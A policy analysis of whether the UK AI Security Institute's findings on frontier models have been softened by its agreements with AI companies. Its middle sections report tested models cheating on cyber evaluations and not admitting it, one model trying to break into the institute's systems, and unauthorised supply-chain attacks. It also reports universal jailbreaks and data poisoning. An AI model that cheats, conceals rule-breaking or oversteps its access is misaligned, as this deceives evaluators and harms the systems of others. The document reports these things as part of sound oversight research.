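The institute's staff know that their work depends on companies giving them access to the next model, and this can influence how they word a report even if no company threatens to withhold access. This is the most plausible form of the concern about access, and it is difficult to test because the influence would leave no written evidence.

Refusing outright has drawbacks for a company, however. When Anthropic left out one model, the national press reported it within days. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the omission a "worrying precedent". Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, used it to argue for mandatory testing, which companies may like much less than voluntary testing. A refusal is also more conspicuous when a competitor has just submitted its own model.

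A company that wanted to show displeasure would do better to reduce its cooperation quietly. It could deliver a model a week before launch instead of a month, leave out the version without safeguards, or take longer to answer questions. To outsiders, this would look like an ordinary rush before a release. The institute itself might not be sure of the reason, and complaining publicly could make things worse. No public evidence shows that any of the four companies has done this, but the public would be unlikely to hear about it.

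The companies also benefit from the institute's help in finding faults. Brundage noted that the institute has more capacity overall than its American counterpart, so a company could not easily get the same help in Washington. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a policy organisation, was more pessimistic, arguing that the US treats its lead in AI as a security asset and that any British AI strategy which relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". The return of access within weeks is only weak evidence against his view, since the White House could make the same request again.

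The government's commercial interests might even help the institute get access to models. Narayan, who reportedly won back its access, also has commercial responsibilities, and an American official may pay more attention to such a minister than to a laboratory director. Nothing in the reports suggests that Narayan offered contracts or softer treatment in return. He did not soften his public position either, warning in a speech on 12 October that frontier AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

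The institute needs the companies' consent and, since the autumn of 2026, at least the tolerance of the White House for American models. The original argument leaves out the White House. The institute has a reason to avoid offending both it and the companies. Even if Britain moved every commercial negotiation to another department, the institute would still depend on decisions made in Washington.

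## Whether the institute's findings have been softened

If the first four premises are right, the AI Security Institute has reasons to treat the companies gently, but its staff may not have acted on those reasons. The best evidence of whether they did is what the institute has published about the companies' models since February 2025, when the government signed the first memorandum. Several of these results must have been unwelcome to OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute has published much less that names Google DeepMind's models.

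### Three forms of capture

Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it examines, and it can happen without bribery. Material capture works through money or favours, informational capture through reliance on the companies' data, and cultural capture through a shared outlook, which often develops because staff have worked for the companies or hope to.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of regulatory capture a year before the first memorandum, calling the risk "real and growing" in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Its members worried that officials without technical knowledge would come to depend on a small group of private experts, and that nobody would challenge the prevailing view. They still wanted closer links with industry, because the government needed the expertise, but with stronger safeguards. The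 minister who gave evidence did not suggest there would be any. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the committee, later complained to the secretary of state that the government had not done enough to prevent capture in key public bodies, Computer Weekly reported.

Some of the committee's witnesses feared that the largest AI companies might persuade officials to concentrate on remote catastrophes. This could lead to rules that kept smaller competitors out of the market, and draw attention away from copyright, bias and reliability. Critics of the memoranda fear almost the opposite. An institute captured in the way the witnesses described would publish alarming findings, so an alarming report is not always a sign of independence.

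The institute's hiring exposes it to cultural capture. On its homepage, AISI advertises "senior alumni from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford" among its technical staff. It pays less than the private sector, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted, so a tester who wants a higher salary may look for a job at a company whose models she has tested. But people who have built these models know where to look for faults. If the institute hired nobody from the industry, it would have to rely more on the companies' explanations, which would increase the risk of informational capture.

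AISI's dependence on companies for information has already limited one published result. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the institute studied whether models' written reasoning mentioned breaking the rules of a test. It left OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of that part of the study because it did not have full access to their reasoning. The institute disclosed the omission, but it could not analyse the missing reasoning without OpenAI's help.

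### How to soften a result without a false statement

If the institute's testers got round a new model's safeguards in ten minutes, an official who wanted to protect the company could soften the finding without changing that number.

Whoever directs the institute's testing could choose another subject, such as the model's knowledge of chemistry, and never ask the team to attack the safeguards. An outsider could compare the institute's work on different companies and notice that it had tested one company's safeguards but not another's. However, they would not see a test that somebody had planned and then dropped.

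She could also delay the report until the company had replaced the model and few customers would care about the findings. Anyone can compare the report's date with the model's release date, but only the institute and perhaps the company know when the testers got their result.

The institute could publish the report on time but call the product "Model A". Readers would know that some company had weak safeguards, but not which one to avoid. Outsiders can easily see when a model is unnamed, so they could check whether the institute names models more often when the results are good.

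Softened wording is the easiest of these methods to check, because anyone with the full report can compare the summary with the numbers, or a minister's press release with both. For example, the summary might begin with the industry's progress and leave the ten-minute figure to a later chart.

Finally, the official could have the result withheld. At most, an outsider would notice that a major model had no report, or that the institute had tested many more models than it had written about.

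Each of these choices can also have a legitimate reason. A delay gives the company time to fix a fault before criminals use it, and anonymity may be a condition of seeing a model early. One example is therefore weak evidence of softening, and repeated choices that favoured the same company would be much stronger evidence.

### The anonymous results

The institute was withholding model names before any of the memoranda existed. When it published its first test results in May 2024, it called the five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow, according to Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024). Later that year, it published two evaluations with its American counterpart that named the models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

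Judging by the titles and summaries on its blog, AISI published no post about a named company's model between 18 December 2024 and 26 November 2025, when it described alignment tests of three Claude models. The government signed or announced the first three memoranda during those eleven months. Although the timing looks suspicious, the institute named many more models in 2026, when all four memoranda were in place. If the agreements had made it more cautious, it should have named fewer.

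AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the most important of the publications that don't name the models or companies tested. It covers two years of tests on more than 30 systems. "We do not label specific models or companies", the institute wrote in the appendix, because it wanted to illustrate trends rather than compare developers.

The testers had found a "universal jailbreak", a method that worked across many kinds of harmful request, for every system whose safeguards they attacked. The report compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to defeat Model A's safeguards against biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. Defeating Model B's took more than seven hours and required a new method. Basic methods that anyone could find still worked on some other recent systems. The institute attributed such differences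 mostly to how much effort each company had put into its defences.

That last finding would be very useful to a hospital or bank choosing a supplier if the institute had named the companies that made the effort. It is also the kind of comparison most likely to cost a company sales. Leaving out the names protected the careless companies, but denied the careful ones credit they might have welcomed. The institute treated all the companies alike, so it was probably not favouring a signatory, though it may still have been trying to avoid offending the industry as a whole.

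The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, was more positive than the report itself. Officials wrote that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards and described the difference between ten minutes and seven hours as a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations". But the report does not identify Model B as the successor to Model A, or even as a product of the same company. The institute had also warned that progress could look "rapid or very muted" depending on which systems one measured. The press release was not false, since it acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable and that protection varied between companies. But its wording mildly softened the findings, which readers could detect from the institute's own report.

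It is unclear whether the companies saw a draft of the report. In its notes on how it presented the data, the institute said that companies had sometimes given it models before release or with different safeguards, but did not mention companies reviewing the report.

The companies probably learn of many results before the public does. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the institute's work with Anthropic and OpenAI as a way to inform governments about risks and help developers strengthen their systems. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the test findings feed into "day-to-day engagement with AI companies". Private reports are useful for fixing faults, but they also give a company the chance to ask for changes before publication.

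### Evaluations that name the model

Since spring 2026, the institute has published several detailed evaluations of named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, some much more unwelcome than others.

AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* within about a week of Anthropic's announcement of the model on 7 April. In the first of two kinds of test, the model had to find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these before April 2025. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

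These results were alarming, but Anthropic had reason to welcome them. The company had announced Mythos as exceptionally powerful, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* recounts that some sceptics suspected it of exaggerating. An independent government laboratory had now confirmed much of what Anthropic claimed. The ministers' letter to businesses then publicised the finding further.

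The institute added caveats to Anthropic's message, however. It pointed out that its simulated networks had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so it could not tell whether Mythos could break into a well-defended system. Mythos had also failed to complete a second simulation, though the institute warned against reading too much into that. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) took the evaluation as support for Anthropic's claims, while DIGIT reported that the question was still open. Both readings are fair, and an institute trying to help Anthropic's publicity would have left out the caveats that DIGIT used. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, the institute reported in May that a newer version of Mythos had completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts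 and the second in three.

The July study of cheating was less flattering. The institute used an automated monitor to search records of its cyber tests for actions that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model in the study, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least sometimes without being told to. When testers asked about it afterwards, the models' answers did not reliably disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. The institute called its figures a lower bound because the monitor could miss cases.

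The institute published evidence that models broke rules and did not admit it, which no company wants its customers to read. It quoted GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview by name. In the worst case, a model given an impossible task ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems. The institute admitted that it had set up the task wrongly, but it did not name the model.

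The next unwelcome result came on 28 September, when the institute announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other people rely on. The institute put both the model's name and the finding in the title of its post.

The institute published this post 25 days after Astra's release. It had tested the model before the launch, so the testers may already have known about the problem when customers started using it. But the post describes the evaluation as new, which makes it more likely that the testers built it after two companies' models misbehaved in the institute's tests that summer.

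The publication date is also good evidence against capture, because the White House's request to withhold new models from the institute had become public four days earlier. The institute had an unusually strong reason to avoid annoying OpenAI, but it published anyway. It did much the same with Anthropic in October, when it published its investigation of Mythos 5 less than two weeks after the first reports that its access had been restored. Its December 2026 report on monitoring was also unfavourable to leading models.

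Google DeepMind is missing from this list. No Google or Cohere model appears in the titles or summaries on the institute's blog up to 26 October 2026. Cohere's absence is easy to explain, since it does not mainly build frontier models. Google DeepMind does build frontier models, and the institute tests them. All nine models in the chart comparing performance on the simulated network attack came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

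Google DeepMind gave the institute the firmest access clause of the four memoranda, yet the public has fewer named results about its models than about those of the other two signatories at the frontier. Google may have insisted on confidentiality, or its models may not have led the field in the cyber tests that the institute was most eager to publicise. Gemini models may also be among the anonymous systems in the Trends Report, or appear in the details of wider studies. The gap is the best place to look for softening, but it does not by itself show that the institute had a bad result to hide.

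### Company money in the institute's research

Two of the four signatories help fund the Alignment Project, a programme run by the institute that gives grants for research on making AI systems do what people intend. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, it began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and the support of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that Anthropic and AWS also provided computing resources.

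OpenAI and Microsoft joined The Alignment Project in February 2026, when new contributions brought its fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The announcements do not give an amount for Anthropic. Neither Google DeepMind nor Cohere is on the project's published list of backers.

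This is a material tie, but probably a weak one. The money goes to outside researchers, typically in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, not to the teams that test models. The institute's annual budget is also more than ten times OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI had little chance to steer the first round, which drew more than 800 applications. The institute shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60 after expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. OpenAI stated in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money did not influence the selection process and would fund additional projects that reviewers had already vetted.

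The longer-term effect could be greater. If the institute wants the fund to keep growing, it will have to ask the same companies for more, and the officials who run the fund will want to stay on good terms with them. Whether this affects the testers depends on how separate they are from those officials, which the announcements do not explain.

The fund's advisory board has company ties as well. One member, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. In its February press release, the government described another, Zico Kolter, as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, but he was also on OpenAI's board when the fund began, as Transformer had reported. Many people with the expertise an AI alignment board needs have links to the leading companies, but the government should have mentioned Kolter's OpenAI role, particularly when announcing OpenAI's money. The Lords committee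 had asked in 2024 for more openness about how the government handles outside interests in senior AI posts.

The institute also does research with the companies. In October 2025 it described work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The three organisations concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed. Joint research can therefore produce unfavourable findings, though this one reflected on the whole industry and not especially on Anthropic.

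### Why published criticism cannot settle the matter

Published criticism is evidence that the institute has not been captured to the extent that a captured institute would have withheld it. The Mythos hacking results are weak evidence, because Anthropic had reason to like them. The Astra result is much stronger evidence. The institute announced in a headline that OpenAI's new model behaved worse than its older ones, which an institute anxious to please OpenAI seems unlikely to have done.

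Even strong examples cover only what the institute chose to publish. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* found that the institute had evaluated 22 anonymised models but published only two detailed evaluations. The number of detailed reports has grown since, but so has the number of tests. Some of the unpublished results may be dull, dangerous to publish or out of date. But the public record would look much the same if the institute were protecting a company by publishing moderate criticisms to look independent and withholding the worst one.

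Outsiders also lack a good comparison group, which would ideally be equally capable models from companies with no ties to the British government. If the institute wrote more harshly about those models, one could suspect it of favouring the signatories. But nearly all frontier companies have some tie. Microsoft, for example, has no AI memorandum with the government, but it contributes to the Alignment Project and began a research partnership with the institute in May 2026.

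The closest candidates for comparison with the signatories' models are Chinese models. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart evaluated the hacking ability of Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading American models. That finding sounds unflattering to its maker, but it may be accurate. Chinese models differ from the signatories' models in too many ways for a fair comparison. Many are open-weight, so the institute does not risk losing access to them, and neither the British nor the American government would mind an unfavourable result.

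Comparing the institute's work before and after the memoranda does not show whether its findings have been softened. The institute published more criticism in 2026 than in 2024, but the models had also become much more capable, and some had acted against real people. Even a somewhat timid institute might have published more criticism when there was so much more to criticise.

Better evidence would have to come from insiders, such as a draft marked with a company's changes or a former tester's account of a withheld result. Neither is publicly known to exist. That is mildly reassuring, since more than a hundred technical staff have worked on these tests and many could easily find jobs elsewhere. But confidentiality rules might keep them quiet, and those who move to an AI company would have little reason to complain about favours done for it.

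### The debate on whether the institute is fit for purpose

By October 2026 the institute had been through a summer of incidents and had briefly lost access to some new models. Taylor asked in *The House* magazine whether it was still fit for purpose, but credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China as they develop more powerful AI agents.

The institute's defenders mostly point to its work. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri called it "highly effective", citing the vulnerabilities it had found and the technical talent it had brought into government. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, partly because of its success. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also thought the institute could be an "honest broker" in technical disputes, since it belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers. This is a good argument for its independence from the American and Chinese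 governments, but doesn't address its independence from American companies.

A better argument that the findings have not been softened is based on Inspect, the institute's free software for testing AI models, which other national institutes and independent evaluators already use. If the institute published an unusually favourable result about a model on general sale, another group could run similar tests with the same software and find the discrepancy, so crude softening is risky. This check is weaker for models not yet on sale and for the most dangerous subjects, where the institute keeps its tests secret.

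In February 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the large technology companies, responded to the AI Security Institute's new name and its work with the defence ministry's laboratory by arguing that evaluation for such critical uses "must be insulated from industry partnerships". She feared that superficial scrutiny would let AI systems pass evaluation before they were ready.

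Her prediction has not come true in the institute's published work. The institute reported a way round the safeguards of every system it attacked, and cheating by every model it examined for cheating. She also objected to the arrangement itself, arguing that the public should not have to rely on the testers' good character. That objection still applies even if the published tests are rigorous, because the institute has since added partnerships and has not published rules to insulate its testers from them.

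MPs have been more concerned that companies can ignore the institute. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's "invaluable work" but listed the lack of independent verification of safety claims among ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee was criticising weak powers rather than softened findings, but the two problems are related because an institute that cannot make a company act has to persuade it, which is easier if they are on good terms.

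The same committee, then called the Business and Trade Committee (2026), complained in a letter of 7 September to the institute's director that a meeting it had requested in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The government had abolished the institute's department that July, and the institute was also dealing with a serious incident in its own tests, so the delay may have been due only to disorganisation. The delay still matters to whether findings have been softened, because MPs are among the few outsiders who can ask the institute's leaders directly what they have decided not to publish.

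## Whether one agreement is worse than two

The fifth premise is that putting testing, adoption and investment in one agreement strengthens the pressures on the institute. Whether it does depends on how closely the two sides linked the three.

When the UK government and an AI company cover security research, investment and public-service adoption in one memorandum, they may only have listed the three matters in the same document. They may also have negotiated them together, so that each side could concede on one matter to gain on another. Or they may have made one matter conditional on another, which is called linkage. President Nixon used linkage with Japan, which got Okinawa back from American occupation and accepted limits on its textile exports.

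A non-binding text can also make one kind of cooperation depend on another. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*, signed in September 2025, Britain and the United States agreed that the document would become operative "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal. The memorandum also covers the partnership between the institute and its American counterpart, so on paper their planned cooperation depends on progress in trade.

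The four memoranda with AI companies have no such condition and list the matters together. The two sides probably negotiated these matters together, since one department was responsible for all four texts and the same two people signed for everything in three of them. But no public record shows who took part in the talks. The institute's staff could have written the sentence about the institute in Anthropic's memorandum quickly, because it only continues existing work.

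Nothing published shows that either side made one part of the relationship conditional on another. An unwritten understanding would not appear in the texts, so the parties' later behaviour is better evidence. OpenAI paused its British data centres in April 2026, but still let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release that September. The same month, Anthropic withheld a model from the institute, and the government went on offering GOV.UK Chat, which uses Claude. Each time, one part of the relationship suffered and the other continued. These are only two cases, and the second probably had more to do with the White House request that Stan described than with any commercial dispute. Still, a company or minister who had linked the two parts would have had a good opportunity to use that link.

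### What linkage does in a negotiation

Most of the research on linkage is about talks between states. In *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, Tollison and Willett (1979) observed that the best-known cases seemed to involve countries using their power on one issue to get their way on others. They also offered an explanation based on the economics of exchange. If each side cares most about a different issue, each can give way on the one it cares about less, and the two sides can reach agreements that would have been impossible one issue at a time.

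Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, found that adding an issue to a negotiation can create or widen the "zone of possible agreement", the range of deals that both sides prefer to no deal, but can also shrink or destroy that zone, or benefit only one side. He warned that unforeseen connections between issues may make negotiators' calculations wrong. Testing and adoption have such a connection, because an honest test result can make the product harder to sell.

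Economists often use "linkage" more broadly, to include joint negotiation. Conconi (2018), in *Linking Trade Policy to Non-Trade Issues*, describes three forms, using a classification by the economist Giovanni Maggi:

- Negotiation linkage means settling several issues in a single negotiation.
- Participation linkage means threatening sanctions on one issue to make somebody join an agreement on another. A government would be using it if it refused to buy from any company that kept its models from the testers.
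- Enforcement linkage means punishing a breach on one issue by retaliating on another, for example by cancelling a chatbot pilot because the company had withheld a model.

The memoranda probably involved negotiation linkage. Their critics mostly fear something like enforcement linkage by the companies, in which a company responds to a harsh report by withdrawing an investment. A harsh report would not breach any of the memoranda, but the threat of withdrawal would work the same way.

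### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how linking adoption and testing in one agreement could both help and harm a testing body. Suppose a government wants to use a company's AI in public services and to test the company's models. Adoption is worth 4 to the government and 5 to the company. Testing is worth 6 to the government but −2 to the company, because it takes up staff time and puts trade secrets at risk.

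| Deal | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption only | 4 | 5 |
| Testing only | 6 | −2 |
| Both, linked | 10 | 3 |
| Both, linked, with a damaging finding | 10 if the company stays, 0 if it leaves | −1 if it stays, 0 if it leaves |

The company refuses a deal that covers only testing, because it would lose 2. If the government offers adoption and testing only as a package, the government gains 10 and the company gains 3 compared with no deal. The testers also get access they could not otherwise get.

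But the company would prefer adoption alone, which is worth 5 to it. It will accept the package only if it believes the government would rather give up adoption than go without testing. A minister who had already announced the new chatbot might not be able to convince it of that.

The package leaves the company 2 worse off than an adoption-only deal would, so it is closer to the use of power than to a mutually beneficial exchange. It would be a mutually beneficial exchange if adoption left the government 1 worse off instead of 4 better off. Neither deal could then happen separately, but the package would be worth 5 to the government and 3 to the company.

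Now suppose that, under the original numbers, the company expects the testers to publish a finding that would cost it 4 in lost sales. The package is then worth −1 to the company, so it would rather leave if leaving would prevent publication. The government would risk losing 10, compared with only 6 if it had a testing-only deal with a company willing to sign one.

This difference can decide whether the public learns about a fault. Suppose that publication is worth 8 to the government because hospitals and banks would then avoid the model, and that the company is certain to leave if the government publishes. Under the testing-only deal, the government would lose 6 if the company left, so it publishes. Under the linked deal it would lose 10, so it keeps quiet. Linkage can therefore help the government gain access while making it less willing to disclose what it finds.

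The company also has more to lose under the linked deal. It would tolerate any finding that harmed it by less than 3, whereas it would leave a testing-only deal worth 1 to it over a finding that harmed it by more than 1. Linkage could therefore make mild criticism easier to publish and severe criticism harder.

Once the finding is public, the company has lost the 4 whether it stays or leaves. Leaving would then lose it another 3 with no benefit, unless it expected more such findings or wanted to frighten the testers. A threat to leave is therefore most useful to the company before publication, when outsiders are least likely to hear of it.

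The example doesn't fit Britain well in one important respect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all let the institute test their models before they signed memoranda with the department. They evidently thought testing was worthwhile by itself, so the government did not need a package to get basic access. For these three companies, linkage could at most have improved that access, while giving the government more to lose. Cohere is the only signatory with no known earlier work with the institute, so it is the only one that a package might have persuaded to take part. But in its memorandum, the two sides agree only that they may explore research together.

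In one result from Conconi's survey, linking two issues makes no difference if the countries are alike, the issues are alike and neither issue affects the other. A country that breaks the agreement then risks punishment on both issues, but it can also gain by cheating on both, and the effects cancel out. In another model she describes, linking independent issues improved cooperation on one at the expense of the other. That result is more worrying for the institute, because the government has limited influence over a company in San Francisco. If it uses that influence to get a data centre, it may have less left to get early access to a model.

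### Two documents signed on the same day

Suppose Kyle and Altman had signed two documents on 21 July 2025 instead of one. The first would have covered research with the institute, the second would have covered public services and AI Growth Zones, and neither would have mentioned the other.

Most of the argument about conflicting roles would still apply if there had been two agreements. Kyle would still have wanted OpenAI's data centres, and the institute would still have been part of his department. OpenAI could still have refused to share its next model, and executives angry about a test result could still have raised it in a meeting about Growth Zones. The officials might even have negotiated both texts at the same meeting.

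Two separate agreements would let either side end or rewrite one without reopening the other. Google DeepMind's memorandum, for example, has a single term of 36 months, so the promise of access to its models expires at the same time as the plans for schools and laboratories. With two documents, the government could have let the commercial plans lapse and kept the access.

Two documents would also be easier for Parliament to judge. An MP could ask what the testing agreement had achieved, and a minister could not answer by talking about a chatbot instead. The government would have found it a little harder to present testing as part of a growth deal, although it could still have announced both documents in one press release. These benefits would mostly help people outside the negotiations follow what is going on, and would do little to help a tester whose minister wanted a less critical report.

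Who negotiates the terms matters more than how many documents contain them. If the institute's director had negotiated and signed the research document a month earlier, without knowing what the department was offering OpenAI, neither side could easily have traded concessions on one subject for concessions on the other. The same would be true of a single document if separate teams had written its sections and neither could change the other's, and that would be less worrying than two documents written by one team.

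### Google DeepMind's second memorandum

Something close to this thought experiment happened in December 2025, when the government published its broad memorandum with Google DeepMind and, on the same day, the company and the institute announced a separate one on research. Besides the work on monitoring models' reasoning, Isaac and Larter listed research on whether a model can harm people's wellbeing while correctly following their instructions. For the research on jobs, the partners plan to simulate real work tasks and have experts score them.

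Under the separate memorandum, the institute's research programme with the company does not depend on what happens to the laboratory or to Gemini for Government. Ministers could drop the commercial plans without renegotiating the research. The institute and the company can also add a research topic without involving the people who handle public services.

But the separation is incomplete. The AI Security Institute called the new research partnership "an important part" of the department's broader one, and the UK government announced the laboratory and the institute's expanded partnership as headline points of the same deal. The broad memorandum, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), also has a section on the institute that promises priority technical access to frontier models. That access matters more to the testers than a joint paper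 on the labour market.

If the aim was to keep testing separate from commerce, the government should have put the access promise in the institute's own memorandum. Isaac and Larter wrote that the research partnership would include access to the company's models, so there may be some overlap. But the only published promise of priority is in the document a minister signed, which also contains plans for a possible sale to departments.

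Economic theory gives some support to both designs. Spagnolo's *Issue Linkage, Credible Delegation, and Policy Cooperation* (2001) modelled two countries deciding how many agreements to make. A single "grand international agreement" was usually best. On some issues a country would lose much more from punishment than it could gain by cheating, and a single agreement let the countries use that surplus deterrence to enforce cooperation on other issues.

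Spagnolo found an exception where cheating on several issues at once was especially profitable. Governments could then do better by giving the issues to independent agencies, if a single agreement would have made that impossible. This worked only if the governments could not easily take the powers back. In his model, a law requiring Parliament to approve changes to an agency's terms was enough. The institute has no such protection, so a separate memorandum does little to stop a minister from changing its work. The model also covers only whether countries keep their agreements. It includes no tester who might be tempted to soften a report, so it does not show whether a single agreement would make the institute less honest.

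### Australia, Canada and the United States

Hassabis and colleagues described Google DeepMind's partnership with the UK government as a chance to "offer a blueprint for other countries". Other governments have combined the same subjects, although Canada did so before the Google DeepMind agreement and Australia did so with a different company.

The Australian Government (2026) signed a memorandum with Anthropic on 1 April that covers more commercial matters than the company's British one. It provides for technical exchanges with Australia's AI Safety Institute and possible uses of Anthropic's models in the public service. The parties will also forecast what infrastructure frontier AI will need in Australia and the surrounding region. Anthropic agreed to follow the government's expectations for data centres and welcomed talks about energy planning. Tim Ayres, who signed for Australia, was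 minister for both industry and science.

The Australian text rules out preferential treatment in procurement, grant programmes and regulatory decisions. This goes further than the British clauses, which are about competition for government work. But the Australian clause does not cover the testers' independence either, because a safety institute's report on a model is not a purchase, a grant or a regulatory decision. The memorandum does let the parties make separate arrangements for particular subjects, which could include testing.

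It is too early to tell whether the combination has affected Australian testing. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Australia was still setting up its institute in late May. The overview describes an agreement with Britain that deals only with safety and security, including good practice in testing AI systems. Australia made this safety-only agreement with another government within two months of signing a mixed one with a company, although the company was the party with a commercial interest.

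Canada has made both a mixed agreement and a commercial one with Cohere. Its June 2025 memorandum covered data centres, AI security and the government's use of Cohere's AI, and the company said it would do research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which Canada's industry department leads. BetaKit reported that Cohere's chief executive, Gomez, was registered to lobby the federal government on several matters, including providing AI expertise to the institute.

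Two Canadian ministers signed another memorandum with Cohere that August. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) describes plans to use AI across government and help Canada export it, but does not mention testing. One signatory, Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement, wanted to make the government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions".

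The August document keeps testing out of a commercial agreement, but it does not reduce Canada's conflict of interest. The Canadian government had already invested heavily in Cohere and was also its promoter and a possible customer. Under its memoranda, Britain has no comparable investment in any of the four signatories. If the Canadian institute tested Cohere's models, its staff would have more reason to worry about the government's investment than about which document covered testing.

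The United States uses separate agreements for testing. On 5 May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the institute's American counterpart, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) reports that they cover evaluations before a model's release and assessments afterwards. Companies may also provide versions of their models with reduced or no safeguards.

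These terms are more useful to testers than anything in the four British memoranda, none of which mentions testing a model before release. That may be an advantage of separate agreements. People writing only about testing have a reason to specify which version of a model testers will get, while a minister's text about national opportunities has little room for such details. Britain may have equally specific terms in unpublished documents.

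Separate agreements did not protect the American testers from political direction, however. The Center made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the Center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The official announcement, reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST’s CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, attributed the changes to the administration's AI plan and to directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

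The Center belongs to the Department of Commerce, which also promotes American business, so its position closely resembles the institute's in 2025, when a single secretary of state was responsible for both testing and growth. The American example is good evidence that companies will sign agreements limited to testing and research, but not that such agreements make testers independent of a government's commercial aims.

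### What a single agreement is good for

A single agreement can be convenient for both sides. Without one, a company that wants to work with the British government may have to deal with several departments, the institute and the Government Digital Service, each with its own lawyers and priorities. A single point of contact can send a question about a model to the right person and notice when two departments are asking for the same thing. Conconi points out that adding issues also makes negotiations slower and more expensive, but that probably mattered little for memoranda that left the difficult questions open. A more serious drawback is that the official who serves as the point of contact will know about both the investment talks and the test, and may want both to go smoothly.

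A single agreement might also give the government more bargaining power. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, studied American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade, where domestic opposition makes concessions difficult. She argued that linking farming to other issues raises the stakes and helps to overcome this opposition, especially when international institutions make the link credible. Something similar could happen inside an AI company, where security staff might not want to give outsiders a model without safeguards, but a sales team hoping for government contracts would have a reason to argue for sharing it.

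Researchers once had little direct evidence that linking issues helps states reach agreements and keep them. *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, which tests both claims empirically, describes the earlier evidence as some suggestive case studies and a few indirect statistical tests.

Britain would also have to be willing to put pressure on AI companies, for example by refusing to buy from one that withheld its models. The procurement clause in the UK government's memorandum with Google DeepMind makes such a refusal hard to justify.

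The best reason for a single agreement is that it can bring security into adoption plans early. A department that learns of a model's weaknesses only after training thousands of staff will find it expensive to change its plans. OpenAI's memorandum provides for sharing knowledge of risks across the whole government, and the GOV.UK Chat team worked with the institute before its public test. A minister who has to approve the security and adoption sections together is also less likely to forget about security.

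But the government does not need a company's agreement for this, because ministers could tell departments to consult the institute before they adopt a frontier model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute could help to set requirements for the firms that check AI systems in critical national infrastructure, but they advise against it "spearheading public sector deployment of AI". That limit is sensible, because if the institute led the rollout, reporting that a product failed the requirements would mean reporting its own failure.

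Premise 5 is therefore the weakest. It applies best to OpenAI's memorandum, which covered both the institute's research and OpenAI's possible role in AI Growth Zones, and so gave ministers a single partnership to defend. Even there, the pressure came mainly from the government's desire for the data centres, which would have been just as strong with two documents.

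## Ways to keep the roles apart

Changing the memoranda would take little effort, but most of the pressure on the institute comes from what ministers want and from its need for the companies' consent. Dealing with those causes would take a reorganisation of government or an Act of Parliament. In December 2026 ministers were still resisting a law that would make testing compulsory.

### Publishing what the agreements have produced

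The least demanding remedy is a yearly public account of each memorandum. It would state which projects count as part of the agreement, how officials chose the supplier, what the government paid, and which models the institute asked for and received. Officials would have to say whether the Ministry of Justice's use of ChatGPT is part of the OpenAI agreement, so they could no longer count it only when it suited them.

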